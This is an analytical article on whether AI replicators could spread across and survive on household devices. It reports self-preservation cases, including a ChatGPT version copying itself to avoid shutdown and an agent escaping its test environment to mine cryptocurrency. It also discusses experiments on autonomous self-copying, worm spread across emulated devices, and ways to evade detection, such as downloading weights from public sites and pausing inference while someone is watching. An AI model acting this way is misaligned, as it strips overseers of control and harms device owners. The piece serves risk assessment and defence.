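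The last number in each Qwen name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. More parameters usually make a model more capable but also take up more memory. Here the newer Qwen beat a model more than four times its size, which matters for cheap hardware because only small models are likely to fit on it.

Anyone can download Qwen's weights, so a Qwen agent can install a copy of its own model on another machine. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so Claude and GPT presumably installed some other model.

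Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said the new part was how quickly the models improved. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's.

Palisade made the task fairly easy. The blog Live in the Future points out that every target ran an application with a weakness that a competent administrator would have patched. The agents had explicit instructions to replicate, and the test software approved their commands automatically. The targets also had graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models quickly. The 81 percent success rate was therefore measured on machines that were easy to break into and powerful enough to host the copy. A replicator outside the lab would have to find such machines first, and people who own expensive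 GPUs probably maintain them more carefully than they maintain a router.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a research worm from June, an agent that searched its network for targets, broke in and copied its weights from machine to machine across a cluster of GPUs. Because the worm stayed on powerful hardware, the study, like Palisade's, provides little evidence about routers and TV boxes, which have nothing comparable to a datacenter GPU.

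### Installing a model on unfamiliar devices

Zhou and Freeman belong to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behavior. On October 12, 2026, they published experiments on whether a replicator could do without datacenter hardware. The three main ones tested different things:

| Experiment | Who did the installing | Model installed | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
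| Hardware setup | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1-8B | Nine types of device | Worked on eight types |
| Shared inference | The researchers | Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 15 real TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Spreading through a network | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1-8B | Eight emulated Android devices | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

No model installed a copy of itself in any of the three experiments. Qwen and GLM-5.2 both installed Llama, a small model from Meta, and the researchers installed Gemma by hand. The results still have some value, since installing one 8-billion-parameter model is probably about as hard as installing another. But the Llama copies only had to run, and didn't need to be capable enough to install anything themselves.

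Ordinary malware authors prepare a version of their program in advance for each kind of processor they expect it to meet, and it fails on anything else. AI models have stricter requirements than most malware, including particular drivers, compatible versions of software libraries and enough free memory. People who install models on their own computers can spend hours meeting these requirements. In the hardware experiment, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B read the error messages, installed what was missing and got Llama running on eight of the nine types of device.

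Some of the nine were much better than anything in a typical botnet. They included a Mac and a computer with an RTX 4090, a top gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Another was the Jetson Nano, a small board that Nvidia sells to hobbyists and robot builders. Success on eight of the nine is good evidence that a small model can adapt to different hardware, but it doesn't mean that one could install itself on eight-ninths of home devices. Most routers don't have enough memory to hold an 8-billion-parameter model.

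It's also unclear how much a replicator would gain from this skill. A few models of TV box made up much of Kimwolf, and a criminal could write an installer for those in advance. Adaptability would help more with less common devices, or after a maker changed its hardware.

### Notes from earlier attempts

Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, could learn from failed installations without further training. When an agent got stuck, the test software started a new one and gave it the earlier agent's notes on what it had tried and what had gone wrong. They ran this for six generations. 量子位 reports that the first generation succeeded 45 percent of the time, and later ones between 61 and 84 percent.

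The 45 percent is consistent with the eight out of nine because the first is the share of attempts that worked and the second is the number of device types on which the model got inference running, presumably at least once.

Repeated attempts would also raise the success rate without any notes. An agent with a 45 percent chance of success would succeed at least once in about 70 percent of cases with two independent tries, and in 83 percent with three. The gain is therefore evidence for the notes' benefit only if the later figures are success rates for single generations. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes them that way. On that reading, the improvement is large and required only some text.

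In the experiment, the test software carried the notes from one generation to the next. Copies scattered across people's homes would need their own way to share what they learned, so 量子位 claims more than the experiment showed when it compares this to evolution, with the whole population improving each time a copy takes over a new device. Notes about one make of TV box may also be useless on another. They would be most useful where a few models are very common, because one success could help with thousands of later installations, but a prewritten installer would be enough for those devices.

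Zhou and Freeman let Qwen3.5-9B consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 when it ran into trouble, but its success rate didn't improve. 量子位's explanation is that the small model was too confused to work out which questions to send. A small replicator therefore couldn't easily make up for its limits by consulting a better model over the internet. This result applies only to a weak model that controls when to consult a stronger one and what to send it. In the network experiment, a setup where a strong model gave the orders worked well.

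### One model across 15 TV boxes

For the shared-inference experiment, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in all. Each had four gigabytes of memory, too little to run their chosen model, the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The model works in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. The researchers put two layers on each box and connected the boxes through a local network, so every piece of output went through all 15 in turn.

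The setup worked, and the boxes together generated 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this was around 18 words a minute. At that rate, the boxes could produce at most about 34,000 tokens a day.

Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so a real group would have to cooperate over the internet, which would slow it only moderately. The boxes took about 2.6 seconds per token. If each of the 15 connections added 50 milliseconds, a token would take 3.3 seconds, and the speed would drop to 0.30 tokens per second. A bigger problem is that the group stops when any one box goes offline, unless another box holds the same layers. 量子位 writes that nobody could stop such a network by unplugging a single box, which is true of the network as a whole but not of the group that the box belongs to.

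Many of the boxes in Kimwolf, such as the X96Q, also had less memory than the ones in this test, so a group would probably need more of them.

Zhou and Freeman estimated the computing power of a botnet the size of Kimwolf, one of the largest ever recorded. According to 量子位, two million boxes in groups of 15 could run about 133,000 copies of the model and produce a total of 80,000 tokens per second. (At the measured 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be only 52,000, so the estimate seems to assume somewhat faster boxes or more efficient sharing.) Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives the equivalent as about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five standard AI servers with eight chips each.

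This is a tiny amount by the standards of AI companies, and anyone with money could rent the same capacity without hacking any home devices. Spreading across many TV boxes would give a replicator little useful computing power, but it would have the advantage that no company could switch it off.

A model small enough to run on a single cheap device doesn't have to be shared among several, but it is much less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a home-automation computer with four gigabytes of memory, of which the model took up only 768 megabytes. It correctly turned a request for "about a third" into the number 33, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of three devices and doesn't exist. This was one person's informal test of a small and fairly old model, but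 it suggests why Zhou and Freeman joined 15 boxes together.

### Eight emulated devices

The network experiment most closely resembles the spread of a worm. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices, used a firewall to cut them off from the internet, and put the worm on one of them. Its task was to find the others, copy its files to each of them, get Llama running there and continue from the new machine.

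GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to complete the task. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. If those counts include the machine it started from, it made 34 of 35 possible copies. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

GLM-5.2 took over the whole network in four of five trials, which shows that it can finish the task and that its success was not a fluke. Five trials are too few to say how reliable it is, since four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 30 to 99 percent.

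Several things made the test easier than real life:

- The emulated devices accepted debugging commands without a password, so the worm didn't have to break in. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise says that the tests left out some security steps.
- The researchers told the models to spread.
- All eight machines were on one network, with no home routers between them.
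- The machines ran the same version of Android in the same emulator, so whatever worked on one should have worked on the next.
- GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, because the emulated devices were too small for it.

The system's reliance on a server is its biggest departure from a true replicator. According to Ornith (2026), an AI developer, GLM-5.2 is roughly comparable in scale to Ornith's own 397-billion-parameter model. Even heavily compressed, at half a byte per parameter, a model that size takes up about 200 gigabytes, which is the entire memory of 50 of the $55 boxes. Switching off the server would have stopped the spreading, although the Llama copies would have kept running. In this respect the system worked like an ordinary botnet, with a command server that defenders can look for and block.

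Zhou and Freeman acknowledge most of this. They call the result an upper bound on success in the real world, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

### What critics said

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Nolan quotes his complaint that the setup was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't show what Anthropic promised in its headline. Kurtzer objected that Anthropic's own test software launched the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines needed no login. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo made similar objections.

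Kurtzer is right that the network experiment involved no hacking in the usual sense. But the missing login is realistic for TV boxes, since Kimwolf spread through the same kind of open debugging access. Starting the worm on the same network as its targets was unrealistic. Kimwolf's operators mostly reached their targets' local networks through proxy networks. An AI replicator would need its own way in, and Zhou and Freeman didn't test whether a model could find one.

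The instruction to spread matters little if the worry is a criminal who wants an AI worm, since the criminal can give the same instruction. It matters a great deal if the worry is that a model might start copying itself against its developer's wishes, which the network experiment did not test. There is some evidence on this from elsewhere. An older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive in a simulation after learning that it was about to be shut down, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Scientists linked to Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent in China broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. Neither case involved a small model on household hardware or ended with a copy spreading from machine to machine.

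The objection that the software launched the agents is fair, and it is related to the use of a separate server. In a complete replicator, the installed copy would have to start up, identify where it is running and continue the process by itself. Here the Llama copies only had to pass a check that they were running, and GLM-5.2 did the reasoning. Kurtzer therefore has a good case that the experiment doesn't demonstrate self-replication. He is less convincing if he means that it shows nothing, because replication requires finding machines, moving the files and getting the model to run, and GLM-5.2 completed these steps on nearly every machine.

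Palisade's study partly fills the gap, because its agents did have to break in and its Qwen models could install their own weights. But the machines had GPUs, and neither study shows that a model could combine these abilities on much worse hardware.

*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) objects instead that the threat is "less novel than it seems". The objection has some merit. Worms have spread without human help for decades, and an operator with Kimwolf's access could have installed a language model on its boxes without using AI to do it. Malware that can deal with a device or an error its author didn't foresee would be new. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick viewed the study more favorably, as a reminder to watch for when models become capable of such things.

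### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Anthropic's warning depends on a forecast by Zhou and Freeman, who tracked how quickly small open-weight models had improved. They estimated that if the pace continued, models of 30 billion parameters or fewer would match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026. They call the estimate rough, and say that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after".

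The limit of 30 billion parameters matters because a model within it might not need a separate server. A 26-billion-parameter model already runs on TV boxes. If a model of that size could handle the spreading in place of GLM-5.2, the boxes could in principle run it themselves.

Success rates on long tasks can rise suddenly, which makes the forecast more plausible than the small models' failures might suggest. 量子位 divides each copy into four stages: finding a target, gaining access, getting the model running and moving on. Seven copies therefore take 28 stages. A model that completes each stage 90 percent of the time and cannot retry will complete all 28 in only 5 percent of trials. At 99 percent per stage, it will complete them in 75 percent, close to GLM-5.2's four out of five. Real agents can retry, so they don't need to be as reliable at each stage. Even so, a model that can handle every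 step separately may almost never finish the sequence, and a modest improvement in reliability could change that.

Test scores from August suggest that the gap was closing but still considerable. Ornith published results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures how well models carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer, a skill close to the one that installing a model requires:

| Model | Parameters | Score |
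|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar in scale to 397 billion | 82.7 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B | 35 billion | 68.5 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 30 billion | 51.7 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 31 billion | 43.4 |

Ornith's 35-billion-parameter model failed nearly twice as many of the tasks as GLM-5.2 and is slightly over the forecast's limit. But it closed almost two-thirds of the gap between Gemma and GLM-5.2, and it is nearly the same size as Gemma. It uses only three billion of its parameters for each token, so it should run reasonably fast for its size on weak processors. Based on memory alone, it would need about 20 of the boxes that ran Gemma.

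These scores came out two months before the forecast, so they can't confirm it, and a general test of command-line work is only a rough guide to replication. Palisade's results are more direct evidence. In May, Qwen 3.6-27B, which is within the size limit, broke into a machine and made a working copy of itself in a third of attempts. That was a single copy on a machine with a GPU, which is probably much easier to set up than an Android TV box, and the success rate was far below GLM-5.2's rate per copy. Still, small models had made complete copies on suitable hardware five months before Zhou and Freeman published, though they had not made a chain of copies across cheap Android devices.

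As of early December 2026, the forecast has less than four weeks left to run. Because the estimate was rough, a miss of a few months would be only weak evidence against the trend. Researchers could test the forecast directly by giving the newest small models the network task, with the directing model running on the devices themselves instead of on a server.

Even a small model that passed that test would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days, and Stanciuc expects each copy to take a day or more. These are estimates for a future replicator, not timings from the network experiment, in which the directing model had a server to itself. They seem reasonable for a group of 15 TV boxes. If setting up a new machine took 50,000 tokens of reading errors and writing commands, the group would need about 36 hours at 0.39 tokens per second. Sending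 the files would be much faster, since a compressed 26-billion-parameter model is about 13 gigabytes, which a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second could send in an hour and a half.

Growing from a first group of 15 boxes to two million, the size of Kimwolf, takes 17 doublings. If each doubling took three days, with no removals and no shortage of targets, this would take 51 days. Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, and at that rate 17 doublings would take 21 hours.

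## Whether unmaintained hardware could sustain an AI replicator

The estimate of 51 days for a replicator to reach two million TV boxes assumes no box drops out. Real botnets lose devices constantly and have to keep infecting new ones. A replicator that doubles only every few days can survive only a few losses, especially if each copy needs several devices. Its chances of lasting on old household hardware therefore depend a lot on where its model runs.

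### Where the model runs

A *single-device copy* stores all its weights and runs inference on one machine. A *split copy* divides the weights among several machines, as in the experiment with 15 TV boxes. A *remote agent* puts only a small program on the device and queries a model running elsewhere through an account it pays for or has stolen.

A copy that runs on a single device needs enough memory there for the whole model, but it doesn't depend on anyone else. Zhou and Freeman point out that the weights become part of the malware, which can either carry them or download them again from a public site. To remove these copies, somebody has to clean, patch or unplug each infected device. An internet provider can cut a device off, which stops the copy from spreading but leaves it running.

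A copy split across several machines can use weaker ones, but they all have to be switched on and connected at the same time. Defenders can stop the copy by removing a machine that holds a piece no other machine has. Defenders can also block the connections between the machines, or whatever the machines use to find each other.

A remote agent needs very little from its host. Many AI agents consist of a general framework, which anyone can download, and a few text files containing the agent's instructions and memories. For agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, these files take up about 50 kilobytes. The weights of a 26-billion-parameter model are about 260,000 times larger. An old router couldn't run the full framework, but it could probably run a stripped-down program that passes text back and forth. Running such a program is the only realistic way for an AI replicator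 to use the routers in TheMoon or AryStinger.

An agent whose model runs remotely depends on whoever runs that model. If the company closes the account, all the copies using it stop working at once, although their text files stay on the devices. If the agent is using a stolen access key, the key's owner may notice the bill. An agent that relies on someone's exposed Ollama server stops when the server's owner adds a password. Payment companies can also cut off the agent's money, and security researchers can look for flaws in the agent's framework. None of these measures requires physical access to a device in someone's home.

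The provider must first notice the agent, whose requests may look much like any other customer's. The agent could also switch providers. Only a few companies sell access to a private model such as Claude, but many host open-weight models, and all of them would have to refuse the agent. That would still require action by dozens of companies rather than two million households.

### Fitting a model into old hardware

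The memory that a model's weights take up is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Developers often release models at 16 bits per parameter, and people who run them on small machines compress them to about four, which makes the output slightly worse. At four bits:

- 9 billion parameters × 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 gigabytes
- 26 billion parameters × 4 ÷ 8 = 13 gigabytes

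Real files are somewhat larger than this formula predicts. The four-bit file for the one-billion-parameter model on Saxton's home computer was 768 megabytes instead of 500, probably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The percentage difference is usually smaller for larger models.

The table assumes that half of each device's memory is free for weights, because the operating system and the text the model is working on also need memory.

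| Device | Needed for 9 billion parameters | Needed for 26 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Router, 128 megabytes | 71 | 204 |
| TV box, 2 gigabytes | 5 | 13 |
| TV box, 4 gigabytes | 3 | 7 |
| PC, 8 gigabytes | 2 | 4 |
| PC, 16 gigabytes | 1 | 2 |

Old routers are clearly useless for sustaining an AI replicator. The table's figures for TV boxes may be too low, since Zhou and Freeman used 15 four-gigabyte boxes where the table gives seven. Its figure for the eight-gigabyte PC is slightly too high, because one PC could hold the smaller model if its owner had few other programs open.

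PCs are also much faster. A processor has to read the weights from memory for each token it produces, so memory speed limits how fast a model that uses all its weights every time can run. The memory in an office laptop supplies perhaps 20 to 40 gigabytes per second, which limits the nine-billion-parameter model to between four and nine tokens per second. That is at least ten times the speed of the 15 TV boxes, which were running a larger model. An unsupported Windows 10 PC would be a far better host than a TV box, if the owner didn't notice the slowdown.

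A device can run a model that doesn't fit in its memory by reading the weights from storage for every token, but this is slow. If a TV box's storage supplies 150 megabytes per second, the smaller model would generate one token every 30 seconds, or about 2,900 a day. At that rate, the 50,000 tokens assumed earlier for setting up a new machine would take 17 days, by which time the average device in Raptor Train had dropped out.

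The most capable models are far too large for this hardware. Some may have more than five trillion parameters, according to Nolan. At four bits each, five trillion parameters take up 2,500 gigabytes, so a single copy would need 1,250 of the four-gigabyte boxes, with each holding two gigabytes of the model.

### How long copies would last

Nobody seems to have observed an AI replicator running on household devices, so this calculation uses assumed rates for illustration. Suppose the number of copies doubles every four days when none drop out, which fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days. The growth rate is then ln 2 ÷ 4, or 0.173 per day, and each copy makes a new one every 5.8 days on average. The growth rate already accounts for failed attempts, so it replaces βv in the earlier formula for R0.

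Suppose also that each copy occupies n devices and stops for good when any one of them drops out. With n devices that could each fail, copies disappear n times as fast:

R0 = 0.173/(n(γ + μ))

If devices last five years on average, the retirement rate μ is 0.00055 per day. The clearance rate γ is either zero or 0.059 per day, based on the 17-day average stay from Raptor Train.

| Devices per copy | R0 with retirement only | R0 with clearance after 17 days as well |
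|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 158 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 105 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 21 | 0.19 |

If these replicators lost devices only through retirement, all of them would spread. The single-device copies would keep going until the vulnerable pool had shrunk by a factor of 316, 29 years after shops sold the last vulnerable device. With clearance, they would still spread, but only to about two-thirds of the pool, and they would begin to die out a little over five years after the last sale.

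The 15-device copies do far worse because, with clearance, the average group would last 27 hours, much less than the 5.8 days it needs to make another copy. Two million boxes in groups of 15 could hold at most about 133,000 copies. Starting from that maximum, only one copy would be left after about 16 days, even though nearly all the boxes would still be plugged in and just as vulnerable. A lasting pool of vulnerable devices is therefore not enough to sustain a population of AI replicators.

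The result depends heavily on the two assumed rates. Most of Raptor Train's malware couldn't survive a restart, but Kimwolf's could, so a replicator on TV boxes might keep each box for longer than 17 days. The 15-device copies would need an average stay of about 87 days to sustain themselves. Even a stay of about 42 days, as implied by the figures for Faceless, would give them an R0 of only about a half. Single-device copies with a 17-day stay would die out if they took more than about 12 days to double.

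Assuming the same doubling time for every arrangement also favors the split copies, since a copy split across 15 devices has to take over 15 more to make one new copy.

An AI replicator might also shorten its own time on the box, because inference would probably make films stutter and prompt the owner to restart the box or throw it away. It could avoid this by pausing whenever someone was watching, but it would then take even longer to spread.

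### Spare devices and repair

The R0 of 0.19 assumes that a group never replaces a lost box, so losing one wastes the other 14. A better-designed replicator would replace it. Each of the 15 boxes would hold just under 0.9 gigabytes of a compressed 26-billion-parameter model, and a new box could download that share in about six minutes at 20 megabits per second.

With perfect repair, it makes more sense to count boxes than groups. At the assumed growth rate, a group gains 2.6 boxes a day and loses 0.9. It would use about a third of the new boxes to replace lost ones and the rest to build new groups. R0 goes back up to 2.9, the same as for single-device copies. Keeping spares lowers R0 because they take up boxes without speeding up the model. Three spares per group would reduce it to 2.4, and a full second set of 15 to 1.5, which is still enough to spread.

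Spares would also help with boxes that are only temporarily off. If each box is on 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are on together only 21 percent of the time. With 20 boxes, any of which can take over any piece, at least 15 are on 99 percent of the time. (Boxes in one country tend to go off together at night, so a group would do better with members in several time zones.)

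The model can't direct these repairs, because it can't produce any output while a piece is missing. Ordinary software would have to notice the gap and fill it. This isn't a major obstacle, since file-sharing programs have found missing pieces on other people's computers for more than two decades. But a split replicator's survival would depend more on that software than on how capable its model is, and defenders could look for flaws in the software, as they do with any botnet.

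### Would anyone be able to shut it down?

Zhou and Freeman argue that defenders would struggle to stop a replicator on household devices, since turning off any one machine would leave the other copies running. Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reports a broader claim by Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research. Ladish told The Guardian that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" because it could copy itself to thousands of computers around the world.

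Past malware offers some support for the idea that unmaintained hardware could sustain an AI replicator. Conficker kept spreading for years after its operators lost control of it, and Mozi survived an update meant to dismantle it. Nobody has managed to clean millions of household devices one at a time. But a replicator that can't be switched off centrally can still die out if it loses devices faster than it gains them, and it loses many when their owners restart them.

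Security experts who commented on Palisade's study in May 2026 thought such a replicator would be too big to hide. Offensive-security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in would be very conspicuous, and that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. Antoine Casanova-Mazet told Live Science that the weights in the study were about 119 gigabytes, and called the result "a worm with a planner attached". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources.

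Watkins is right about the largest models. A model with five trillion parameters at four bits each would take more than 11 days to send over a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per second. But the argument about size is much weaker for small models in homes. A compressed 26-billion-parameter model takes up 13 gigabytes, about a ninth of the size of the file that Casanova-Mazet described, and 4.5 gigabytes would take half an hour to send over the same connection. Hardly any households monitor their networks, although companies often do.

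Watkins also thought that criminals using AI to speed up familiar attacks were a more realistic concern than a model roaming the internet. This seems right for now, but a criminal could release a replicator and lose control of it, much as Conficker's operators lost control of their worm.

Another objection is that a capable replicator wouldn't use TV boxes, because it could rent better hardware. This idea predates the recent experiments. *Evaluating LMAs Realistic Tasks*, a 2023 report from the Alignment Research Center, tested four agents built from GPT-4 and Claude on tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves, and found that they could complete only the easiest. The center's evaluation team later became METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In 2024 METR described a threat model in which rogue AI agents make money, for example through scams, and spend it on computing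 power.

Tests from 2025 suggest that renting computing power was also the easier part of replication. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran seven leading models through RepliBench, a set of tasks that a replicator would need to complete. The best models did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating the websites of companies that sell it, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to keep their access. Palisade's results show that models have since become much better at copying themselves. Keeping access for months is a different skill, which neither Palisade's study nor the network experiment tested.

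A replicator that controlled a lot of TV boxes would get more inference by selling access to them and renting chips with the money than by running a model on them. The $70,000 a month that GreedyRat may earn would pay for 40 H100 chips around the clock at up to $2.40 an hour each, roughly what the cheaper cloud companies have charged in recent years. Those chips would match the computing power of all two million Kimwolf boxes, and GreedyRat has far fewer boxes.

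Renting computing power requires accounts and payments, which companies can block. A replicator might therefore keep some copies on household devices as a backup, even if they ran slowly. Many TV boxes can store 13 gigabytes of weights, and an inactive file wouldn't make video stutter. But a replicator would gain very little by storing an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download the same weights from a public site.

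An old copy would also fall behind newer AI. The Dispute Index distinguishes copying a model to new hardware from a model improving itself. A copy that survived on TV boxes from 2026 to 2031 would face defenders whose AI had improved for five years, unless it replaced its weights with newer ones.

According to a September 2025 study that Live Science mentions, an AI agent's ability to copy itself doesn't automatically make it dangerous, and its goals, autonomy, persistence and access to tools matter far more. For replicators that survive on cheap devices, the harm they would do also depends on speed.

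### What a slow model could do

At 0.39 tokens per second, a group of 15 boxes could write about 110 short scam emails a day, assuming 300 tokens each. All 133,000 groups together could write about 15 million. The model would be too slow for a phone conversation, and a problem that required 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take it 14 hours.

A botnet's usual work needs no inference. Ordinary code can flood a website or relay traffic, and the model would only have to run when that code failed, such as on a new type of device or after a server was blocked. Kimwolf's human operators took hours to restore service after Lumen blocked their servers. A group of boxes could write a 2,000-token program in about 85 minutes, so slow inference wouldn't necessarily make a replicator slower than people at this kind of repair. But small models still make a lot of mistakes on long tasks, so the program might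 not work.

This makes a hybrid more plausible than a replicator that runs a model all the time. Most of the devices would run conventional malware, and a few PCs or a rented server would run the model. Such a botnet could grow as fast as an ordinary one as long as it encountered only devices that its existing code could infect. Defenders could slow its adaptation by finding the machines that run the model, but the conventional malware would keep running without those machines.

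### Defenses

An AI replicator that carries its weights has to move much more data than Mirai did, and an internet provider can see how much data a household sends even when it can't read the contents. A TV box normally receives far more than it sends, so one that uploads several gigabytes is suspicious. A phone backing up photos can upload just as much, so the provider would need to know which device sent the data. It could find out through a router it supplied.

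The replicator could avoid most of this by having each new box download the weights from a public site, since a TV box that downloads 13 gigabytes looks like one that is streaming films. The site's staff might not notice either, because popular open models get so many downloads that another 133,000 over several weeks could easily pass for ordinary demand. They could look for downloads by TV boxes, which have little legitimate reason to fetch a language model, but malware can disguise the kind of device it runs on.

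Once a split copy is running, it sends very little data, perhaps a few kilobytes per second of results from one box to the next. The pattern is more unusual than the volume, because the same 15 or so homes would be exchanging data day and night. Providers would probably have to cooperate to spot it, since the homes could be in different countries.

If an AI replicator infected a decoy device that imitated a vulnerable one, the decoy could capture the replicator's instructions and any notes from earlier attempts, and would show which model it was using. Each convincing decoy would also waste the 36 hours or so that a group of TV boxes needs to set up a machine. To bring the R0 of 2.9 below 1, decoys alone would have to waste two-thirds of all attempts, which would take nearly two decoys for every vulnerable device. One server can imitate many devices, but most decoys would have to appear inside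 home networks, where the TV boxes are, and a capable model might learn to recognize them.

Split copies also depend on every box doing its share of the calculation correctly. A decoy that joined a group and returned wrong numbers could ruin everything the model produced. If 5 percent of the boxes available to a replicator were such decoys, 54 percent of groups of 15 would contain at least one. That share would rise to 79 percent if 10 percent of the boxes were decoys. The replicator could check results by having two boxes do each calculation, but it would then need twice as many boxes.

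Quarantine by internet providers has the best evidence behind it. In the experiment by Çetin and colleagues, it cut the median duration of a Mirai infection from 66 hours to 26. If it shortened the average time an AI replicator stayed on a device in the same proportion, from 17 days to just under seven, R0 for a single-device copy would fall from 2.9 to about 1.2. The replicator would still spread, but decoys that wasted a fifth of its attempts to spread would be enough to make it die out.

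Quarantine would also work before the owner did anything. If the household were cut off from most of the internet, an agent there that relied on a model hosted elsewhere would lose access to it, and a copy split across devices in several places would lose the device in that home. A copy that fit on a single device could keep running but couldn't spread beyond the home.

These estimates assume that every provider takes part, but few providers currently quarantine customers. If half of the infected devices were on networks whose providers did nothing, the replicator would stay on a device for about 12 days on average, and R0 would be about 2. The replicator would survive mainly on those networks and would keep reinfecting devices on the others.
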